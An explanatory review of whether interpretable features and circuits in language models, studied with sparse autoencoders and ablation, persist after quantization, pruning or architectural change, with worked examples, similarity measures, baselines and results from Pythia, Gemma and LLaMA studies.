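# Whether interpretable structure survives quantization, pruning and architectural change in language models

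## What do quantization, pruning and architectural change do to a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. Researchers take one set of trained weights, usually at the 16-bit precision of the original release, and look for the internal parts that represent a concept or carry out a task. Their findings concern that particular model, but people often run a compressed version of it. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compares the 350 gigabytes needed to store the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 16 bits each with the 192 gigabytes of memory on a top Nvidia processor. To serve such a model cheaply, or run a smaller one on a laptop, people shrink it first. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero or removes whole components.

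Developers often compress a language model after researchers have analyzed it. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, note that researchers commonly study the full ("dense") model and fit their tools to it before a pruned copy goes into service. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, similarly complains that engineers accept a quantized model when its text prediction or benchmark scores stay close to the original's, and rarely check whether it still computes in the same way. A safety audit of the original model may therefore describe the compressed one well or badly, and benchmark scores can't show which. The audited and deployed models differ even more when a developer replaces the original with a successor built on a different architecture.

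### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a candidate for what comes next. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. In between, a transformer (the architecture of most current language models) keeps one vector for each token position and updates it layer by layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

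h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions, and f(l) is the output of its MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. The running sum h is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts it into logits.

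Most of a language model's weights are in the matrices of its attention and MLP layers. In the LLaMA models that Sun, Liu and colleagues pruned in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), these matrices hold about 99% of the weights. Quantization and pruning usually alter only these matrices; Duan, for instance, left the embeddings and normalization layers at full precision. All layers read from and add to one running sum, the residual stream, so an error in an early matrix slightly changes the input to every later layer.

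Perplexity is the usual measure of the total damage. To calculate it, one runs the model over a text, averages the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and takes the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to pick evenly among ten tokens, so lower is better. Duan points out that cutting the text into short blocks, each starting without context, can inflate perplexity, and that comparisons are safe only within one protocol. Perplexity also averages over everything the model does, so it reveals little about which internal parts have changed.

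### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as a word being French or a name having occurred before. Most researchers in this area work on the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing text. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defends this view but calls it a hypothesis, and offers three competing definitions of "feature" without committing to any.

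A model can store more than n features in a space of n dimensions if it tolerates some overlap, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. This is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed it in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active together, so the benefit of storing more of them often outweighs the interference. Compression adds further noise, and the toy model doesn't show which features of a real language model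 can tolerate the extra noise.

Superposition also explains why single neurons make poor units of analysis. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activation h with d numbers and encodes it as a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. It then decodes z into an approximation ĥ of the original:

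z = ReLU(E h + e)

ĥ = D z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The matrices E and D and the offsets e and b come from training. Each column of D is one direction in a learned dictionary, and the matching entry of z records how strongly that direction is present. The dictionary is larger than the activation on purpose, since the idea is to give each overlapping feature an entry of its own. The one that Duan used for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, has 16,384 entries. Training minimizes

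‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the second penalizes the sum of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Some later designs drop the sparsity penalty. TopK SAEs, for example, keep the K largest entries and set the rest to zero.

This objective does not measure how the model uses its activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss the variables the model computes with. An inactive entry does not prove that the information is missing either, since a more specialized entry may have absorbed it. Testing whether the model uses a feature requires changing z to some z′ and observing the output. The clean way to do this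 is to replace h with h + D(z′ − z), which keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Replacing h with the decoded vector would mix the effect of the edit with the SAE's errors.

An SAE is fitted to the activations of one model. Compression changes the model's weights, which shifts the activations. The SAE may still be accurate on the compressed model, or its results may look like damage when the model's workings have only moved slightly outside the SAE's range.

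### Circuits and the Mary-and-John sentence

Features describe what a model represents. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example, from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect-object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object.

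Wang and colleagues scored success by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The difference was positive, meaning the right name had the higher logit, 99.3% of the time. Rai and colleagues recommend this measure over the probability of the right answer because it cancels out components that merely raise both names' logits. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model reaches only 79.7% accuracy on the task, presumably because "Mary" there must have a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary, not just "John".

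The circuit Wang and colleagues described has 26 attention heads. At its core, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice and pass this signal to the "S-inhibition" heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name. The "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. A few other heads make "Mary" a less likely output, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why.

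Researchers test whether these heads are responsible for the behavior by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and observing how the model's performance changes. The crudest version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the average value of their inputs, so they instead used each head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but preserves the grammar. Rai and colleagues describe another option, resampling, which inserts the component's output from one other prompt. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of everything outside the circuit with averages, the remaining heads still reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. This figure measures the circuit's faithfulness, its ability to reproduce what the whole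 model does on the task.

Two findings complicate any comparison of this circuit before and after compression. First, when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been mostly idle took over the copying. This partial compensation, known as self-repair, means that a damaged model can keep giving the right answer through different components. Second, the published circuit is incomplete even for the undamaged model. A deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently, by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

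### Rounding the weights

The simplest quantization is round-to-nearest (RTN): scale each weight, round it to the nearest allowed level, scale it back. In the per-channel version that Duan used, all the weights that feed one output of a layer share a scale s. With b bits per weight,

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

ŵ = s · round(w / s)

At 4 bits the top level is 2³ − 1 = 7. Suppose one output has the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. The largest is 0.70, so s = 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing the weights by 0.1 gives 7, −3.1, 1.2 and 0.4. Rounding gives 7, −3, 1 and 0, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. Rounding can therefore also prune weights, as it did here by setting the smallest one to zero. At 8 bits the top level is 127, the steps are about 0.0055 wide, and the same weight becomes 0.039.

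The scale depends only on the largest weight, so one large weight increases the rounding error in the others. If the first weight doubles to 1.40, the step becomes 0.2, and −0.31 is rounded to −0.40 and 0.12 to 0.20. Engineers limit this effect by giving each small group of weights, often 128, its own scale.

Round-to-nearest quantization (RTN) does almost no harm at 8 bits but performs poorly at 3. Lin and colleagues found that the perplexity of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, rose from 10.86 at 16 bits to 23.54 with RTN at 3 bits, even with the weights quantized in groups of 128. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) improves on RTN by rounding the weights one column at a time and adjusting the remaining weights after each step to keep the layer's output on sample text as close as possible to the original. AWQ, Lin and colleagues' own method, scales up the weights that multiply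 large activations before rounding and scales the activations down to match. This reduces the relative error in those weights and lowers OPT-6.7B's 3-bit perplexity to 11.39.

A feature lost under 4-bit RTN could well survive 4-bit AWQ, so bit-width alone is a weak description of how a model was quantized. RTN is convenient for research because it is simple and needs no sample text, but several widely used software packages, including Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, have adopted AWQ. GPTQ and AWQ are both designed to preserve a layer's output, but neither method's objective includes a term for features or circuits.

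Everything above concerns weight quantization, which stores the weights at low precision but keeps activations at 16 bits as the model runs. The common case, with 4-bit weights, is called W4A16. Activation quantization also rounds the values that flow through the network, typically with both weights and activations at 8 bits (W8A8). It is harder in one respect, because a few activation dimensions have extreme values that stretch the rounding scale and leave the other values too coarsely rounded. LLM.int8(), a well-known remedy, keeps those dimensions at higher precision. Rounding the weights introduces errors that are the same for every input, while rounding activations introduces new errors at every token, so results for one don't necessarily apply to the other.

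The methods described so far are all applied after training and take hours of computation at most. A model can also adjust to low precision during training, but this takes a lot of computation for large models, and Lin and colleagues note that people usually quantize after training instead.

### Removing weights

Pruning needs a rule for which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest, but a small weight can have a large effect if its input is large. Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, therefore scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input, which measures how strong that input is over some sample text. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights separately for each output.

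The four weights from the rounding example show how much this can change. At 50% sparsity (the share of weights that are zero), magnitude pruning removes 0.12 and 0.04. Now suppose the inputs have norms of 1, 1, 1 and 20. Wanda's scores are then 0.70, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.80, so it removes −0.31 and 0.12 and keeps 0.04, the weight that 4-bit rounding removed, because it has the highest score. Inputs can be this uneven in practice. Sun and colleagues cite earlier findings that in models with about 6 billion parameters or more, a few dimensions carry values about 100 times the typical size. Much of the interpretability work on compression uses smaller models, where the two rules may differ less.

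*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) estimates how much a layer's output would change if one weight were removed and the others adjusted to compensate. For a weight w, the estimated error is w² divided by the matching diagonal entry of H⁻¹, where H records how the layer's inputs vary together. If two inputs tend to rise and fall together, the weight on one can largely compensate for removing the weight on the other, so the estimated error is small. SparseGPT makes these adjustments when it prunes, whereas magnitude pruning and Wanda leave the remaining weights unchanged.

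Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, by its average accuracy on seven tasks:

| Method | What decides whether a weight goes | Changes the weights it keeps | Accuracy at 50% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | – | 60.0% |
| Magnitude | its size | no | 46.9% |
| Wanda | its size times the norm of its input | no | 54.2% |
| SparseGPT | estimated output error after compensation | yes | 54.9% |

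On LLaMA-65B, Wanda lost only 0.3 points at the same sparsity, and Frantar and Alistarh likewise found that larger models lose less. Damage measured on a model of 70 million parameters is therefore not a safe estimate for one a thousand times larger, though these results don't show that features in large models are safer too. Magnitude pruning benefits less from size. On OPT-175B it preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%, while SparseGPT reached 50 to 60% with minor losses. The methods rank the same way by damage to SAEs, and Gupte and colleagues attribute this ranking to "perturbation energy", a measure of how far pruning moves a layer's output.

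In their basic form, these methods are unstructured, meaning the zeros may fall anywhere in a matrix. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or components, which actually makes the model smaller but reduces accuracy much more. A compromise, 2:4 sparsity, requires two zeros in every four consecutive weights because some Nvidia chips can exploit that pattern. With Wanda on LLaMA-7B, this requirement lowered accuracy by another 5.7 points.

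Unstructured pruning leaves every attention head in a circuit in place but with fewer nonzero weights, whereas structured pruning may remove a name mover head entirely. Removing the head amounts to a permanent zero ablation, so any self-repair the model can do becomes part of its normal operation. Developers may also retrain the model after structured pruning. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) combines structured pruning with distillation, in which the smaller model learns to imitate the larger one, to produce a compact model for Polish. Such training can restore the model's outputs while also changing how it computes them.

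### Altering a model or training another

Quantization and pruning modify a trained model. Changing the architecture usually means training a new model from random initial weights, so the comparison is between two separately trained models rather than between a model and its modified version.

Elhage and colleagues point out that some representations, such as word embeddings, have no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture singles out one set of axes. Applying an invertible linear transformation M to such a representation, and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that read from it, gives every individual coordinate a new meaning but leaves the model identical, because the two cancel. They count the residual stream among these representations, so the meaning of its coordinate 400, for example, depends on the particular training run.

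A compressed model keeps those accidents. Rounding replaces each weight with a nearby value in the same position. GPTQ and SparseGPT move weights further, but they are designed to reproduce the original layer's output in the original coordinates. A researcher can therefore look for a direction found before compression in the same coordinates afterwards, and can apply the old SAE to the new activations without converting them. Structured pruning weakens this correspondence when it narrows the residual stream, and long retraining can gradually weaken it too.

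Two separately trained models do not share a coordinate system, even if they have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, so a direction found in one has no set meaning in the other. Testing whether a feature is present in both requires a way to match the two spaces, and a poor match looks the same as a missing feature. If the architectures differ, the components may not correspond either. Mamba, for example, carries information forward in a fixed-size state instead of using attention, so it has no attention heads that could be name movers. It may still complete the sentence with "Mary", but whether it does so by an equivalent mechanism is a question about universality, the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features and circuits. Evidence from rounded or pruned copies of a single model cannot answer that question.

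## How can one tell whether a feature or circuit is still the same?

A compressed model keeps the original's coordinates, so the most direct check is to measure a feature the same way in both models and compare the results. But a feature may still fire on the same words while having less influence on the output, and a circuit may lose half its attention heads and still produce the correct answer. Researchers therefore use several tests, and a feature or circuit can pass one and fail another.

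### Comparing features

Duan ran an original model and its quantized copies over identical text and passed all the activations through a frozen SAE, meaning one trained on the original and left unchanged. For each feature this gives two lists of numbers: its activation x at every token in the original model, and its activation y at the same tokens in the quantized one. The survival score is the Pearson correlation between the lists:

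c = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The sums run over all tokens, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion. Duan counts a feature as survived if it scores above 0.9, damaged if it scores below 0.5, and degraded in between. Duan excludes features that fire on 0.1% of tokens or fewer. For Pythia-70M, a small research model from EleutherAI, that means a feature must fire on more than about 200 of the 200,000 tokens to be counted.

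Because the SAE stays fixed, any difference in the readings comes from the model. But the correlation ignores scale. If a feature's activations on four tokens go from 0, 0, 4, 8 to 0, 0, 2, 4, the correlation is still 1, although later layers now receive half the signal. The correlation can also drop when the compressed model represents the concept as clearly as before but along a slightly rotated direction, because the frozen SAE then picks up a weaker and noisier signal. That drop matters to someone who wants to keep using the old SAE as a monitor, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the concept.

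A cheaper test asks how well the frozen SAE reconstructs the new activations as a whole. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation h, and h̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 0, and always guessing the average gives 1. A related measure, loss recovered, inserts the reconstruction into the running model and checks its predictions. It is 100% if the model predicts text as well as it did with the real activation, and 0% if it does no better than with that activation set to zero.

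Both numbers are averages, so a feature that fires on one token in a thousand could vanish without changing either much. A low FVU also doesn't guarantee that the model still works. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied a published SAE to Google's Gemma 3 1B after magnitude pruning zeroed half of the model's weights. The FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.077, so the SAE still captured 92% of the variance, but the model's perplexity exceeded a million and the average number of active features per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5.

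If feature directions may have moved, one can train a new SAE on the altered model and look for the old features in its dictionary. The new features come in a different order, so the researcher has to match them to the old ones, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). A common cutoff is 0.7. Two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space almost never reach it, but it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, so a feature counted as surviving may have changed direction substantially.

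The pairing rule matters as well. Suppose the old dictionary has features A1 and A2, the new one has B1 and B2, and their similarities are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

One-way matching counts an old feature as surviving if its similarity to any new feature is above the cutoff. A1 and A2 both match B1, so survival is 100%. Mutual-nearest-neighbour matching requires each feature to be the other's best match. Only A1 and B1 qualify, so survival is 50%. Greedy matching pairs the most similar features first, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.30, below the cutoff, so survival is again 50%. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and here it gives the same result as greedy matching. Borobia and colleagues mainly report mutual nearest neighbours, the strictest of the three rules they tried.

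Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match features with the Hungarian algorithm and require that a feature get the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, whether one compares encoder or decoder directions. Taking each feature's best match instead of using the Hungarian algorithm made little difference in their data. All these rules can fail when the new SAE splits one old feature into several narrower ones, because the information is still there but no single new feature matches.

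Cosine similarity can't be used to compare features from separately trained models, because the models share no coordinates. One can instead run both models on the same text, record when each feature fires, and find the feature in model B whose activations correlate best with those of a given feature in model A. If the models divide text into tokens differently, the researcher must first align the positions. The correlation shows only that two features fire together. A feature for French and a feature for accented letters would correlate strongly in many texts. Matches can also arise by chance, since the best of 16,000 candidates is more likely to look like a fair match to a rare feature than one candidate chosen in advance.

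A looser test is whether the two sets of features have a similar overall structure. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, credit Lan and colleagues with finding that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models. The spaces can be similar even when few individual features in one set have a match in the other.

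None of these measures tests whether the model uses the feature. Testing that requires making the same edit to the feature in both models and comparing how the outputs change. In a narrower experiment, Borobia and colleagues took the 100 features with the best matches after pruning and the 100 with the worst, and switched them off one at a time. They measured the change in next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Switching off a well-matched feature generally changed the probabilities no more than switching off a badly matched one.

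This result is a useful warning against inferring a feature's importance from its geometry. But the experiment inserted the SAE's edited reconstruction into the model, so the SAE's own errors may have masked the effect of a single feature. Self-repair can also hide a feature's role, in the original model as much as in the compressed copy.

### Comparing circuits

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of parts they have in common divided by the number of parts in either:

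J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If an old circuit has heads 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a new one has heads 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share three of five distinct heads. Their Jaccard index, J, is therefore 0.6, although three quarters of each circuit is the same. If the new circuit has only heads 1 and 2, J is 0.5, and one can't tell from that number that the new circuit lies entirely inside the old one. The index also gives marginal and essential connections equal weight. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own use of the index.

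One can also measure the old circuit's faithfulness to the compressed model without searching for a new circuit, but the result depends heavily on how strict the ablation is. A circuit found by an automated method is usually a set of connections between components, yet many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that this lenient version raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An old circuit could therefore pass such a test in a compressed model because of connections that were never part of it.

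Even a strict test has a problem, because ablation feeds the remaining components inputs they would not receive in normal use. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found for four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the full model's behavior less well on new prompts.

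The result also depended on the type of ablation. In the Greater-Than task, the model must complete a year so that it is later than one already mentioned. Among edited versions of the published circuit for this task, the score favored the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. The resampling errors were mostly small. Across the four tasks, the wrongly preferred edited circuit was worse by about 1 to 4 percentage points on average. But Geng and colleagues measured "behavior" under resampling too, so their standard for which circuit is worse isn't independent of ablation. A slight drop in faithfulness after compression is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has changed, but a collapse is informative if the same ablation was used before and after.

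Two circuits can also carry out the same steps, such as those of the Mary-and-John task, with different components. To compare algorithms, a researcher finds which components perform each step in the new model, then tests that explanation with interchange interventions. The researcher takes the internal value thought to encode "the repeated name is John" from one prompt, inserts it into the run on another, and checks that the answer changes as it would if the model used that algorithm. Tigges and colleagues, as cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, followed this task through the training of Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the algorithm stayed stable while the components carrying it out changed.

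Two models are more likely to share an algorithm when it is described coarsely. Franco and colleagues, also cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that a name mover head can keep its role across sentence templates while carrying entirely different internal signals. The copying step is then the same but the signals that drive it are not, so any claim that the algorithm is the same has to specify the level of description.

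### How much do the measures vary when the model hasn't changed?

A similarity score after compression means little without a baseline from the same procedure on an unaltered model. For retrained SAEs, that baseline can be low. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights, and they shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so one can't dismiss them all as noise.

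A researcher who trains an SAE with a new seed on a quantized model and recovers 42% of the features may therefore have found no effect of quantization. The appropriate baseline also varies between studies. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, agreement between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training, and it was lower for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty. Earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller ReLU SAEs had reported more than 90% agreement.

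The amount of training text also has a large effect on which features an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Both SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as the reference, so similar reconstruction doesn't show that two SAEs have learned the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features will converge with more data if, among other conditions, there is only one best set of features and training finds it. Nobody has shown that real models satisfy those conditions.

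Two SAEs trained from the same seed can agree just because they started from the same point, so sharing a seed doesn't solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, used the same seed, and they suspect this is why another team could match features across layers. Borobia and colleagues apparently used the same seed for the SAEs on their original and pruned models, so the 1.1% to 3.9% agreement they found between SAEs with different seeds is not the right baseline for their survival rates.

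Some of the disagreement between seeds may be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features carry little of the signal needed for reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur from seed to seed. If so, the SAEs are dividing the same space in different ways, and a feature could lack a match after compression only because the new SAE divided the space differently. Duan's frozen SAE avoids this noise, but it tests only one dictionary's features, and an SAE trained from another seed would have supplied a different set.

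Circuit discovery has the same problem. EAP-IG, a widely used automated method, estimates the importance of each connection from gradients instead of running the model once for every ablation. Méloux and colleagues applied it to 100 resampled versions of the same dataset for each of three tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. If the circuits found before and after quantization overlap by 0.56, they may therefore differ no more than they would if the dataset had been resampled.

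Changing the method's settings altered the circuits more. For the Mary-and-John task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the overlap between one variant's circuit and the most typical circuit was 0.071. The circuits had only 9 and 6 connections, with one in common, and each disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence that the model has many good circuits. The Greater-Than result is more troubling because two circuits that each disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts had an overlap of 0.086. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable. They add that instability may come from noisy estimates, so it doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct.

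Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences between circuits matter. In their copying task, the model sees a string of unrelated words, later sees the first five again, and must produce the sixth. They varied only how common the words were. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, a slower method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. They obtained 75 circuits from three runs for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

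In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, but two runs within the same band overlapped by only 0.385, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. Connections that ACDC selected in only one band were also general-purpose. When added to the connections common to all five conditions, they helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. A core of connections selected in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters, but a core limited to connections selected in all conditions recovered only 14% to 71%.

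A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer, and confirmed by ablation that different components carried them out. The tests behind the negative result did distinguish those circuits. They did not cover individual token positions or features inside a component, where the frequency bands might still differ.

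High overlap can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent across examples. With EAP-IG, a median of 89% of the components in a single example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. But the circuits were not specific to the task. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, and ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. A compressed model could keep these general-purpose components, and so score a high overlap, while losing whatever was particular to the task.

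Circuits made of individual neurons showed the reverse. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced performance by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's, but a median of only 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in half of the examples. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. EAP-IG and another method, RelP, produced component circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23. Li and Subramani also compared each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and mix of components, because removing any tenth of a model does damage. This control is even more necessary when testing an old circuit in a compressed model, which may have less spare capacity.

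### Which measure supports which claim?

FVU and loss recovered support a claim about the SAE as a whole, namely that it still fits the model's activations. Claims about particular features and circuits need the following evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The old SAE can still detect this feature | Frozen-SAE correlation, plus a check on the feature's strength | A nearly harmless change, such as 8-bit rounding |
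| The altered model still represents the feature | A match in a retrained SAE | SAEs retrained on the original, with seeds handled in the same way |
| Separately trained models have the same feature | Correlated activations on the same text, plus similar effects when edited | The best match that chance gives among as many candidates |
| The feature still does the same job | The same edit in both models, with the same effect on the output | Edits of equal size to other features |
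| The same components still carry out the task | Overlap, plus strict faithfulness of the old circuit | Repeated discovery on the original, circuits for other tasks, and random sets of equal size |
| The model still uses the same algorithm | Interchange interventions at a stated level of detail | A case with mechanisms known to differ |

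## Do features survive quantization?

Nearly every feature that Duan tracked kept firing on the same tokens with 8-bit weights, but only one in seven or eight did with 4-bit weights. Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with RTN and used a frozen SAE to compare each feature's activations before and after on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The SAEs read the residual stream at layer 4 in Pythia (the fifth of six, counting from zero) and layer 12 of 26 in Gemma. The table uses Duan's correlation cutoffs of 0.9 for survival and 0.5 for damage. The perplexity columns show the change from the 16-bit original.

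| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: survived / degraded / damaged | Perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: survived / degraded / damaged | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% / 1.7% / 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% / 0.9% / 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% / 13.7% / 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% / 18.7% / 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% / 36.6% / 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% / 48.7% / 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% / 49.5% / 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% / 66.4% / 5.9% | +17.7% |
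| 4 | 14.5% / 47.8% / 37.7% | +371% | 12.4% / 32.9% / 54.7% | +46.1% |

These percentages leave out most of each dictionary. Only 5,688 of Pythia's 32,768 SAE features and 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384 fired often enough to be included. A feature for a rare and dangerous topic would probably fire on fewer than one in a thousand Wikipedia tokens and so be missing from the table.

The "degraded" category is broad, covering correlations from 0.5 to 0.9. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one list of activations explains in the other, which is 81% at the upper cutoff and 25% at the lower. On Gemma at 6 bits, the median correlation was 0.903, so a small change in the 0.9 survival cutoff could change the 51% survival rate substantially. Duan reports this sensitivity for Pythia at 6 bits, where 80% of features survive with a cutoff of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95. The ranking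 of the bit-widths is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. At 6 bits, the damage from rounding is mostly partial, and outright loss becomes common only at 5 bits and below.

The measurement is stable. Comparing the 16-bit Pythia with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every feature, and the share of features that survived 6-bit quantization ranged from 63.0% to 64.4% across three random samples of 100,000 tokens.

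The choice of layer matters far more than the choice of text. At Pythia's layer 2, 99.95% of features survived 6-bit rounding and 94.7% survived 5-bit rounding, compared with 62.4% and 38.0% at layer 4 of the same rounded model. Duan presents layer 2 as a sign that the result is not specific to one site. Survival falls there too, but at lower bit widths, so the 62% figure for 6 bits applies only to layer 4. One likely reason for the gap is that each layer adds rounding errors to the residual stream, so more have accumulated by layer 4. The two layers also have different SAEs, which could contribute, and Duan did not separate these explanations. The Gemma results cover only one layer.

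### Which features fail first?

Features with a high peak activation are the most likely to survive quantization. When Duan sorted features into four equal groups by their peak activation in the 16-bit model, the share that survived 6-bit quantization rose from 13% in the lowest group to 96% in the highest on Pythia, and from 5% to 92% on Gemma. Duan also used logistic regression to predict survival from four statistics of the original model: how rarely a feature fires, its mean activation, its peak activation, and its concentration (the peak divided by the mean). Given one feature that survived and one that did not, the regression ranked the survivor higher 92% of the time on Pythia and 97% on Gemma. A researcher could therefore estimate which features are at risk before quantizing the model.

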